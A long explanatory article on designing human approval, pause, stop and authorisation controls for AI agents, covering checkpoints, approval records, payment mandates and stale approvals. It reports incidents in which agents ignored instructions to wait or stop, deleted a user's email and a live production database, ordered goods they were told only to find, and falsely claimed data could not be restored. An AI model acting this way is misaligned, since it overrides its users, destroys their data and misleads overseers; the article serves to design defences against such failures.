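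If the seller approves each action, they see every email exactly as it will go out, but they have to review 60 requests, and none of these will show that the agent has forgotten a customer. The seller could spot the omission when approving the finished result, because they would see all the emails together, but that is too late if the agent has already sent them.

The seller can combine the three. The seller approves the plan, the agent prepares all 60 emails as drafts, and the seller reviews the whole batch just before it goes out. The seller then gets the overview of a final review while the emails can still be changed.

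A refusal also means different things at different points in a task. If the seller refuses one email, the agent can't tell whether the wording is wrong or the whole price rise is a bad idea. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the approach behind it. In their survey, 69.2% of practitioners interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52.3% checked the result at the end, so some must do both.

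In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. It presented the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which may well be true, but the figures don't prove it.

One reason is that a plan contains many steps. Suppose people object to each step 3% of the time, as they do with permission requests, and reject a plan if they object to any part of it. They would then reject 39% of plans with 16 steps, even if they paid no more attention to each step than to a permission request.

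People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring another design or realising on reading the plan that they asked for the wrong thing. Anthropic notes that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which people are right to approve. About half of the active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands through without a prompt, so the requests that people see are not a fair sample.

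A rejection rate doesn't measure the share of harmful actions that users catch. Users who rejected 3% of permission requests would have perfect results if those were exactly the harmful ones, whereas users who rejected 39% of plans at random would miss 61% of the bad ones. To compare reviewing plans with reviewing single requests, researchers would need to plant known errors in both and count how many errors users catch.

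Anthropic has since made its automated reviewer the default for most individual users and small teams, in place of human approval of each action. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Checking partway through a task

The rule for when asking is worthwhile covers one decision at a time, but agents often work through long sequences of steps, where an early mistake spoils everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should pause for confirmation during such a task. Salerno and colleagues cite this study, along with Yan's comparison of approval designs, as evidence that the timing of a decision affects how well it works.

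Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks, including travel booking and image editing. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the agent finished to check its work. When the result was wrong, most of them looked back through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time to a correct result. Its main inputs are the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time it takes to confirm, look back and redo. Suppose the next checkpoint is three steps away and each step has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 72.9%. The chance that the first error comes at step one is 10%, at step two 9%, and at step three 8.1%. For each possible first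 error, the model adds the time needed to find it and redo the work from there. It works backwards from the end of the task and picks the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time.

Checkpoints cluster where the agent is unreliable. In one five-step example, the agent had a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85–90% chance for each of the others. After step one, the model placed checkpoints at steps two, three and five.

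In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice with different content, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but less time searching for errors and redoing work.

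Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added about 4.5% when it came late. This is a good reason to check an agent's first few steps, particularly on an unfamiliar task. Participants sometimes misjudged where checks were needed. Many considered the shopping task trivial and wanted fewer checks there, although agents often failed at it.

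These results don't show that checkpoints prevent harm. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to look for one. The researchers' model also assumes that a person who checks will always notice a mistake, but participants in the earlier observations missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The time savings depend on how reliable the agent is. The researchers based the simulated agent's accuracy, 87.5% to 93% per step, on runs of real agents. At 90% per step, an agent completes a ten-step task correctly about 35% of the time, which is close to the benchmark results they cite. At 99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time, and checkpoints would save much less rework.

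The model also accounted only for time, so a schedule that minimises time could place a checkpoint one step after a payment, when the money has already gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other factors, such as money and risk, and add mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

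## How software makes the agent wait

A checkpoint before a payment is mandatory only if the agent can't pay until somebody approves the payment. An instruction to ask first can't guarantee that, so the developer has to enforce it in code by withholding the tool or the password until then. Summer Yue and Jason Lemkin both relied on giving their agents clear instructions to wait.

### Summer Yue's inbox

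Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had tested an OpenClaw agent for weeks on a small practice inbox. She then ran it on her real one and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". On 23 February 2026 she posted that the agent had begun deleting her email anyway and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and a comment in one of them described trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed all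 its processes.

Accounts differ on how much email she lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue blamed compaction, but the cause is less certain than the commands. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces older text with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. This would explain why weeks of practice went well. To use invented numbers, say the model can take in 150,000 words and the average email has 200. A practice inbox of 100 emails would have 20,000 words and never trigger compaction, but a real inbox of 5,000 emails would have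 a million words, well over the limit.

That diagnosis is plausible, but it is Yue's own. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. Compaction is also a weaker explanation for the ignored messages, since she sent them while the deletion was under way. A model reads a new message only when the software around it passes that message on. Yue's messages may have waited in a queue, or the model may have received them and carried on.

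Afterwards the agent wrote an apology and saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. The rule may survive compaction better than a chat message does, but it doesn't block a command because it is still an instruction.

### Replit and the live database

Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. On the ninth day, during the freeze on changes, the agent ran the command that erased the live records. The freeze was a verbal instruction, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

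Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the live one the application's users depend on. He called this unacceptable and, NDTV reports, promised a refund and an investigation.

Lemkin described the agent as going rogue and accused it of lying. The agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", which Tom's Hardware and others repeated. That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text, not a log of what caused the action. The agent also falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin, who recovered it himself, suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The claim could have been an honest mistake, since the Replit documentation that The Stack quotes describes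 rollback, which restores an earlier version, as affecting the development environment, where programmers try out changes.

If Yue is right, her agent had lost its instruction. Lemkin's agent probably still had the directive, because it mentioned the directive when describing its own failure, so better memory alone might not have saved his database. Replit's main remedy, an automatic separation between development and production databases, didn't depend on knowing the cause. Masad also announced better rollback and a "planning-only" mode that would let users work with the agent without risking live code.

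### Withholding the tool or the password

Separate databases help only if the agent lacks the password to the live one. Lemkin's agent could have done most of its work on a development copy, and Yue's agent needed only to read email to suggest deletions. With a read-only login, her agent could not have deleted anything, even if it had lost every instruction she gave it. A separate program could have held a login that allowed deletion and deleted only the emails she approved.

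Intercepting tool calls is more flexible, since the agent can propose any action and the software holds the risky ones for approval. But it covers only the calls that pass through the check. Yue's agent worked through a command line, which can do almost anything the computer's logins allow. If the chair seller's developer adds an approval check to the mail tool but leaves the agent a command line and the mail password, the agent may respond to an error in the mail tool by sending the email from the command line, without requesting approval. The developer can prevent this by keeping the password in a separate service that sends an email only when it finds a matching approval.

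Witchel makes a similar point in the UT Austin lecture, using the example of a program that publishes grades by contacting the university's course system directly. That request never triggers a coding tool's permission prompts. The operating system can limit what the program can access, but it can't check whether a grade is right. Only a check inside the grading program can hold the grades until a teacher approves them.

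Where the developer attaches a check also affects whether it runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, checks on input run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on output run only for the agent that produces the final answer. An agent in the middle could issue a refund without triggering either. OpenAI therefore advises putting the check next to the tool that carries out the action. Some tools don't allow this, because the kit's approval setting doesn't work for command lines that run in hosted environments.

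Instructions are still useful alongside these checks. A model told that the seller wants to review refunds can gather the order details first and explain its proposal. It may also recognise a risky click that code can't identify. If the model doesn't follow the instruction, the check in code still holds the refund.

### An enforced pause, step by step

LangGraph, the framework underneath LangChain's approval layer, handles a pause in much the same way as OpenAI's kit. Such a pause might occur when a chair seller's agent proposes a $900 refund for five returned chairs.

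1. The software intercepts the call. In OpenAI's kit, the developer marks a tool as always needing approval, or writes a short rule that examines each call. One illustration in OpenAI's guide to the kit holds an email only if its subject contains the word "refund". If the rule requires approval and no decision exists for that call, the tool doesn't run. Requests from subagents surface in the main run, so the seller finds them all in one place. In LangGraph, the developer places a pause command in the code, possibly inside the refund tool itself, so that every part of the agent that uses the tool meets the same check.

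2. It saves the agent's state. LangGraph writes a checkpoint and files it under an identifier for that conversation. LangChain tells developers to keep checkpoints in a database once real users depend on the agent, because a restart erases anything held only in the computer's working memory. OpenAI's kit turns the state into text that the application can store. If the developer updates the agent while the refund is waiting, the old state may not fit the new code, so OpenAI recommends storing a version number with it.

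3. The application notifies the seller. Both kits hand the pending request back to the developer's application, which then has to reach a person. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample from a company whose software keeps long-running jobs alive through crashes, makes notification a step of its own. The sample only prints a message in a terminal window, which the seller would never see; a real version would send an email or a chat message.

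4. The seller decides. One chair came back scratched, so the refund should be $850. LangChain's approval layer lets the seller edit the amount, though LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large change can lead the model to rethink the task and run the tool again. OpenAI's guide describes only approving and rejecting. The seller would reject the refund with a short note, and the model would propose a new one that needs its own approval.

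5. The application resumes the agent from the saved state and passes in the decision. In LangGraph the application has to supply the same conversation identifier, since a new one starts an empty conversation.

The code that enforces a pause can have bugs too. LangGraph pauses by raising a special kind of error, so if the surrounding code catches all errors, it also catches the pause and the request never reaches anyone. When several requests are waiting, LangChain's default mode matches answers to them by order, so an interface that sorts refunds by size could attach the seller's "yes" to the wrong refund. A newer mode matches them by identifier, and LangChain plans to make it the default.

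A subtler bug can make the software carry out an action that a person refused. LangChain's layer checks the developer's rule again when the agent resumes. Suppose the rule requires approval only outside business hours. The agent proposes the refund at 7 p.m., and the seller refuses it at 9 the next morning. By then the rule no longer requires approval, so the software ignores the refusal and issues the refund. The developer should base the rule on something that stays the same for that call, such as the amount.

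For companies that already have an approval system for payments, LangChain's LangGraph guide recommends treating the signal to resume only as a sign that the person has come back, and looking up the decision in that system. If the decision is still pending, the agent pauses again.

### Why resuming can repeat an action

LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps called nodes. After a pause, it restarts the interrupted node from the first line, not from the line where it stopped. Suppose one node adds five returned chairs to the stock count, pauses for approval of the refund, and then pays it. When the seller approves, the node starts again and adds the same five chairs again, leaving the stock count five too high.

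The simplest remedy is to put the stock update after the pause or in a node of its own. The developer can also make the update idempotent, which means that repeating it doesn't change the result. For example, the developer can replace "Add five chairs to stock" with "Record five chairs as returned on order 118", which is idempotent as long as the system keeps one return record per order.

The refund comes after the pause, but it can still happen twice. Suppose the payment service pays the customer and the agent's server crashes before it records the payment. After the restart, the software finds an approved refund with no result and pays another $900. An idempotency key prevents this:

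1. Before the first attempt, the software creates a unique code for this refund and saves it.
2. It sends the code to the payment service with the refund.
3. The service pays and stores the code with the result.
4. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay.

The code must stay the same every time the software attempts a given refund. If the node generates a new code each time it restarts, the payment service treats the two attempts as different refunds and pays both. Many payment services accept such codes, but ordinary email has no equivalent, so the software may have to search the sent folder before it tries again. The code also doesn't limit how long an approval lasts or how many different actions it covers, so those limits need separate rules.

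People can also cause duplicates. In LangChain's newer mode, if an application submits several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run even though their requests still appear as pending. A seller who sees those requests and answers them again runs the tools twice. LangChain advises checking the answers before submitting them together, or submitting them one at a time.

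### Scheduled jobs have nobody to ask

An agent shows a permission prompt only if its developer has built one. Coding agents have prompts because their developers built them for a person sitting at the screen, and somebody who uses a coding agent all day may expect them from any agent. But if the chair seller schedules a program to email payment reminders at 2 a.m. and its developer hasn't built a prompt, the emails go out without anyone being asked.

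A developer can split the job in two. At 2 a.m. the agent drafts the reminders, saves them as approval requests and stops. The seller reviews them at 8, and a second program sends the ones the seller approved. One consultant in Goldman's article was happy for an agent to track news while he slept, but was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback. With the job split this way, the agent could draft the answers overnight without sending any.

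LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer unless the developer adds a time limit. Temporal provides time limits that survive a crash, and its sample cancels the action if nobody answers in time. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises blocking the action if the review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable.

When the software blocks an action, it should give the seller something to act on. Witchel recommends returning the reason, the facts the software observed and a proposed next request. For example, the seller might read in the morning that the program held back one reminder because the customer's payment arrived at 1:40 a.m., and see a proposal to send a receipt instead.

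### Stopping an agent mid-task

An approval check holds an action before it starts. It doesn't stop an action that the owner has already approved or one that never needed approval, so a running agent needs a separate way to be stopped.

The software can enforce that control by checking a stop setting before every tool call and refusing all further calls once the owner switches it on. Stopping the agent shouldn't depend on the model reading and obeying a message, as Yue's attempts from her phone did. A stop setting might not have been enough for Yue, because one of her agent's commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a single looping command can delete thousands of emails without another tool call. The stop control therefore has to end running processes too, which Yue did by hand. It should also cancel the agent's logins, in case a process is still running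 on another machine. Even then, it can't recall a request that a mail or payment service has already accepted.

Before connecting an agent to anything real, owners should test the stop button from wherever they are likely to be. Yue's practice inbox had shown her that the agent made sensible suggestions, but a stop button that works only at the host computer is little help to someone in another room with a phone.

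Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its own models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and to stop working autonomously when their authorisation expires, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). If finishing a task would break a rule, the model should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet trained any model on it. It expected a revised version to guide development from 2027.

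InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes one of Microsoft's test scenarios, which tests whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the completed part on its own initiative. This requirement is sensible because undoing an action is another action. Suppose the chair seller stops the agent after it has emailed 25 of 60 customers about a price rise. If the agent tried to undo its work, it might send those 25 customers a retraction, when the seller only wanted to fix a typo in the remaining 35 emails. The agent should stop, report which emails have gone out, and leave the next step to the seller.

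The examples in Microsoft's appendix are synthetic conversations, so they can test how a model responds to a request to stop, but not whether the request reaches the model while it is running commands. Even a model that obeyed every stop message it received would have kept deleting Yue's email if her messages were waiting in a queue.

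## What an approval covers and how long it lasts

A service that releases an email or a payment only when it finds a matching approval needs an exact test for a match. If the chair seller approves paying a $3,000 timber invoice, the approval shouldn't cover a payment of $3,400, a payment to a different bank account, or a second $3,000 payment the next day. The software can distinguish these from the approved payment only if the approval request described one exact action and the software stored enough detail to recognise that action later.

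### What an approval request must show

In the UT Austin lecture, Witchel rejects a button marked "Approve deployment" as too vague. The lecture's sample request, for publishing a make-up quiz, names the course, the quiz and the one student who will take it. It also contains the opening and closing times with their time zone, and a way to check that nobody has changed the questions. For the timber invoice, the difference might look like this:

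| | Too vague | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Sort out the timber bill | Make a bank transfer |
| Target | The supplier | Northside Timber, account ending 4417, invoice 2086 |
| Amount | The usual | $3,000.00 |
| Recipients | Let them know | Payment notice to the supplier's accounts office only |
| Timing | Soon | Today at 4 p.m., Chicago time |
| Reversibility | (Missing) | The bank can't recall the transfer once it has gone |

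The software should take these details from the pending tool call, not from the agent's summary of it. The model writes the two separately, so a simple mistake can make them differ. If the summary lists $300 and the call contains $3,000, an approver who reads only the summary agrees to a $300 payment, but the software will pay $3,000. The summary can still give a reason for the payment, as long as the screen labels it as the agent's explanation.

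Raw details can be hard to read, though. The quiz request identifies the student only as 44301, which few teachers would recognise. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should look up the name and show it beside the number. It should also expand a group such as "regular customers" into the 60 addresses that will get the email. The developer should write the line saying whether the action can be reversed, since that depends on the bank's rules and the model might guess.

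Before asking a teacher for approval, Witchel's design checks that the request has all its fields, that the course and the students exist, and that the agent may request this kind of action. This keeps teachers from having to review invalid requests, such as a grade for a student who doesn't exist.

### The approval record

Once the approver agrees, the software stores a record. Witchel's has five fields:

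| Field | Contents | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | A fingerprint of the exact action | The software could run a different action |
| Approver | The signed-in user | Nobody could check that this person had the authority |
| Issue time | The moment of approval | Nobody could tell whether a later change came before or after the decision |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after the issue time | An unused approval would stay valid for ever |
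| Single-use number | 32 random characters | One approval could release the same payment twice |

A cryptographic digest, or hash, is a short string that a fixed calculation produces from data of any length. Witchel uses SHA-256, a common calculation that produces 64 characters. The same input always produces the same digest. Changing a single character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a digest. The software can therefore recalculate the digest just before the action runs and compare 64 characters instead of the full request. The request can't be recovered from the digest, so the software also has to keep the full request if anyone will want to read it later.

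The software must put every action into one fixed format before calculating its digest, because "3000" and "3000.00" are the same amount but have different digests. Including only a file's name, such as "scores.csv", is a more dangerous mistake than skipping this step, because the action's digest then stays the same when somebody edits the scores. Witchel's quiz request avoids this by including a digest of the questions, so the digest of the whole request changes whenever the questions do.

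Just before the action runs, the software makes these checks:

```
function may_run(action, approval):
    if approval is missing:                            refuse
    if approval.approver lacks authority for action:   refuse
    if now >= approval.expires_at:                     refuse
    if digest(action) != approval.digest:              refuse
    if not mark_used_once(approval.number):            refuse
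    allow
```

The last three checks come from Witchel. In the final one, the software must look up the number and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the program could each find the number unused and pay the supplier.

A crash can still use up the approval without paying the supplier, if the program stops after marking the number as used but before paying. One solution is to store the payment's idempotency key with the used number and allow a retry only with that key, so that the payment service doesn't pay twice.

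The agent must not be able to write these records, or it could create its own approval by mistake. Inside one company, a database that only the approval page can write to is enough. If another company has to rely on the record, it needs a digital signature made with a secret key, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

### One changed score among 120

Witchel sets this problem as a class exercise in which an unattended program is ready to publish grades for 120 students. Its approval request contains a course ID, an assignment ID, a digest of the class list, a digest of the score file, the number of students and a proposed expiry. One score changes after the approval.

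Say the teacher approved at 4:00 p.m., and at 4:05 an assistant corrected one score from 71 to 77. At 4:06 the program is about to publish, so it builds the action again from the current files and compares the two versions (these digests are invented and shortened):

| | Approved at 4:00 | About to run at 4:06 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course and assignment | Same IDs | Same IDs | Yes |
| Number of students | 120 | 120 | Yes |
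| Digest of the class list | 5e0… | 5e0… | Yes |
| Digest of the score file | b21… | 94c… | **No** |
| Digest of the whole action | 7fa… | c38… | **No** |

The correction changes the score file's digest, which changes the digest of the whole action, so the program has to stop. The simpler fields don't reveal the correction, because the class still has the same 120 students and the approval has nine minutes left. Even a check on the class average would probably miss it, since six extra points for one student raise the average by only 0.05.

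The teacher now has to approve the whole publication again. The other 119 scores haven't changed, but the teacher approved the file as a whole, and the old record contains no separate approval for any part of it. The new request gets its own digest, expiry and single-use number.

However, the teacher needn't reread all 120 scores if the software kept the approved file. The software can compare the two versions and show that one score rose from 71 to 77 and the rest are unchanged. The digests alone show only that something changed.

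The developer could instead create 120 approval records from the teacher's one decision. Then 119 grades could go out on time while one waited. That would suit refunds to unrelated customers, but it is riskier for grades because the correction might be the first sign of a marking error that affects the whole class. Holding back every grade gives the teacher a chance to check for one.

### The European rule for payments

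European banks already have to run a similar test on many electronic payments. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers payments that need strong authentication, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication then produces a code for that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

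A company may also authorise many payments together, like the 120 grades. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code for a batch had to cover every account in it, given that one file can contain thousands. *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, the European Banking Authority's reply, confirms that it does. Changing, adding or deleting a single account invalidates the code.

For amounts, though, Article 5 requires the code to cover only the batch's total. Suppose a company approves €2,000 for one supplier and €3,000 for another, and a mistake swaps the two amounts. The total and the payees don't change, so under the rule's wording the code could remain valid. A digest of the whole payment file would expose the swap, so an agent's software should calculate one even if the bank doesn't.

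The regulation lets banks skip strong authentication in some cases, including payments to anyone on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries. But the payer has to authenticate strongly to create or change that list. This is a good model for an agent's standing permissions, which are approvals given in advance for a class of actions. The agent can make routine payments without requesting approval, but has to request it for any change to the permission itself.

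The EU is preparing to replace the directive behind these rules. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to purchases by agents. Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. A FIDO working group will review and develop it further, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, so it may still change considerably.

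The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. The merchant first signs a description of the order, and both mandates contain a digest of it, so a payment mandate for one order doesn't work for another. The user approves on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model.

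A user who is present sees and approves the final order, while one who will be away approves limits in advance, in an "open" mandate. The agent later prepares a "closed" mandate for one order and signs it with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the order against the user's limits. In the worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one named shop for an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent commits to a payment of $199, which is within the approved limit, though the user never saw that price.

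An approval with only a price limit leaves the agent a lot of freedom. If the chair seller let an agent spend up to $200 on castors overnight, it could buy $199 worth of the wrong size without exceeding the limit. AP2 therefore lets a checkout mandate specify acceptable items and quantities as well as merchants.

Different companies' software also has to interpret the limits in the same way. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a program that doesn't recognise a limit to treat the order as failing it. A misread unit is harder to detect. AP2 defines the price limit in whole cents, but the example below the definition contains 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend $20,000.

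Several orders could fit the same open mandate. The agent must not try a second order unless it has received a rejection of the first. This rule relies on the agent to follow it, so the payment company should keep its own list of used mandates. For repeat purchases, the user can set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget.

Payment companies have begun testing similar records. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes an agent buying a cup of coffee through Mastercard's system, which recorded what the consumer had authorised. The card standards body EMVCo is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to share such information. They don't routinely exchange it today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

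### Approving a single transaction online

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives a token and presents it with each request, but the token often permits much more than the current task requires. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid token that permits checkout. The person may have approved that access weeks earlier.

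Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a separate token for each sensitive transaction. Their example is a payment of £5,000:

1. The agent asks a payment service to make the payment.
2. The service holds off and returns a signed description of the payment, including the amount and the payee.
3. The agent passes the description, unchanged, to the user's application, which sends it to an authorisation server.
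4. The server checks the signature, works out who has to approve the payment, and asks that person.
5. If the person agrees, the server issues a token for that payment. It may narrow what the description contained but not broaden it.
6. The agent tries again with the token, and the payment service checks that the token matches the payment.

Since the payment service writes the description, the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it is about to do. Rosomakho and colleagues forbid basing the decision on the agent's description. The main drawback is that the protection exists only at services that adopt the scheme.

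Related proposals cover other parts of the process. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that clicking "yes" in an agent's own window isn't enough, and that the agent must obtain an authorisation the service can verify. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes that the authorisation server sign a record of the text on the screen, the user's click and the time. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) deals with processing inside a service, where several programs may handle one request and each must be able to identify whose it is.

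All four are internet drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Each version expires after at most six months, and none is a finished standard.

| Draft | Standing at the IETF | Date and stated expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Rosomakho and colleagues | Individual proposal | June 2026; expires 27 December 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Individual proposal, for information only | June 2026; expired 3 December 2026 |
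| Liu and colleagues | Individual proposal | March 2026; expired 17 September 2026 |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Adopted by the OAuth working group | Version 7, January 2026 |

### Choosing an expiry

The sample expiry times in these documents vary widely. Rosomakho and colleagues' token lasts two minutes, Witchel's approval 15 minutes and AP2's open mandate an hour. A sample token in Liu and colleagues' draft, for shopping during a one-day promotion, lasts more than 13 hours. The European regulation lets a payer who has logged in to an account stay idle for no more than five minutes, but Articles 4 and 5 don't set a lifetime for the payment code.

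AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish an open mandate's task, which a developer can estimate from past runs. Suppose 95% of the chair seller's approved refunds run within a minute and 99% within ten minutes. The seller would have to approve five refunds in every 100 a second time with a one-minute expiry, but only one with a ten-minute expiry. A one-day expiry could avoid at most that one repeat approval, and it would leave any unused approval valid all day.

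Approvals that expire too soon also wear people out. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards institute, warned against "consent exhaustion" at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

The time limit for answering a request should be separate from the approval's expiry. In Rosomakho and colleagues' example, an unanswered request lapses after five minutes. That may be long enough for somebody shopping at a screen, but not for the chair seller at lunch. The seller's software could keep a refund request open until evening and start the approval's ten-minute limit only when the seller answers. It should also update the request's details when the seller opens it, so that the seller isn't relying on information from noon.

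A short expiry doesn't work if the seller approves at 5 p.m. a payment that should run at 2 a.m. The approval then needs a start time as well as an end time, and AP2's payment mandates can include both. An approval for 2:00 to 2:15 a.m. couldn't be used at any other time. Even with a short window, the other checks are still needed, because a price or the score in Witchel's exercise could change within minutes of the approval.

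### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular key on particular data, but the key may not be the approver's. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandate instead of the user, after the user has approved it on the company's screen. The merchant then has to trust the company to show the right details, obtain the user's consent and keep the key away from the agent.

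The text on the screen can also differ from the rule the software enforces. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to add "something cheap" to a shopping cart on the night of 11 November. The screen offers to add items under $50 to the cart during that day's promotion, until 11:59 p.m., and the user confirms. But the sample rule in the agent's proposal checks only that the amount is no more than $50. It doesn't distinguish between adding an item to the cart and buying it, and it doesn't limit the number of items. The sample token also takes effect that morning, although the user specified the night.

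A production system would presumably have a fuller rule, but the same kind of gap could remain. Luitel recommends keeping the user's original request alongside the enforceable version so investigators can compare them after a dispute. AP2's records can help establish what the user approved, but, as Luitel points out, they don't determine who bears the loss.

A signature can't show that the approver understood the request. In Liu and colleagues' sample record, the user's confirmation comes 15 seconds after the acknowledgement, but the record doesn't show whether the user read the terms in that time. If the teacher in Witchel's exercise approves the corrected grades without opening the file, the new approval will still pass every check in the code.

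## Checking that an approval still holds before acting

An approval can match the pending action, be unexpired and unused, and still be wrong to act on. Suppose the chair seller approves a $7,200 quote for 40 chairs at 3:05 p.m., and at 3:10 the price per chair rises from $180 to $195. The email hasn't changed, so its digest still matches the approval. The software can catch the problem only by checking the price list before it sends the email.

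### Four causes of a stale approval

A stale approval no longer covers the action about to run. The seller's approval of the quote could become stale in four ways:

| Cause | What happens to the quote | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The mail server is down from Friday to Monday | The approval's expiry time |
| Changed action | The agent adds a 5% discount after the seller approves | The digest of the email |
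| Changed circumstances | The price per chair rises to $195 | The current price list |
| Withdrawn authority or purpose | The seller cancels the approval, or the customer buys elsewhere | The current status of the approval and of the customer's enquiry |

The expiry time protects the seller against changes the software can't see, such as a customer phoning to ask for 30 chairs instead. An approval can expire while it is still correct, since the chairs may cost the same on Monday as on Friday.

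An expiry time alone doesn't detect changes made to an action after its approval. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee approving a purchase of machinery, then the quantity and delivery address changing two minutes later.

Changed circumstances are harder to detect because the action stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves paying an invoice and then blocks the vendor. The invoice, the amount and the bank account do not change.

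A new fact can also change who has to decide. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, then a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The claim now needs senior approval, so asking the original approver again would not be enough.

Authority can lapse even if nobody withdraws it. Wee, in *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, cites a rule from an influential summary of American agency law, the law on people who act for others. A human agent's authority ends once the agent should reasonably conclude that the person they act for would no longer agree. The rule doesn't apply directly to AI systems, so Wee uses it only as an analogy, but it is a good test for the quote. If the customer has written to say they bought their chairs elsewhere,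 the seller would no longer want the quote sent, even without having cancelled the approval.

Wee focuses mainly on changes to the agent itself, which matter most for standing permissions. In one example, a company lets an agent place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers, and the agent checks a live register before each order. An update then makes the agent rely on each supplier's status at sign-up instead. Months later the company removes a supplier from the register, and the agent still places a £40,000 order with it. The agent's account and spending limit never changed, but the update removed a check that the permission depended on. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes deciding in advance which changes to an agent's memory, tools or workflow leave a permission valid, and setting a limit on the agent's authority that no such change can raise.

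### The gap between checking and acting

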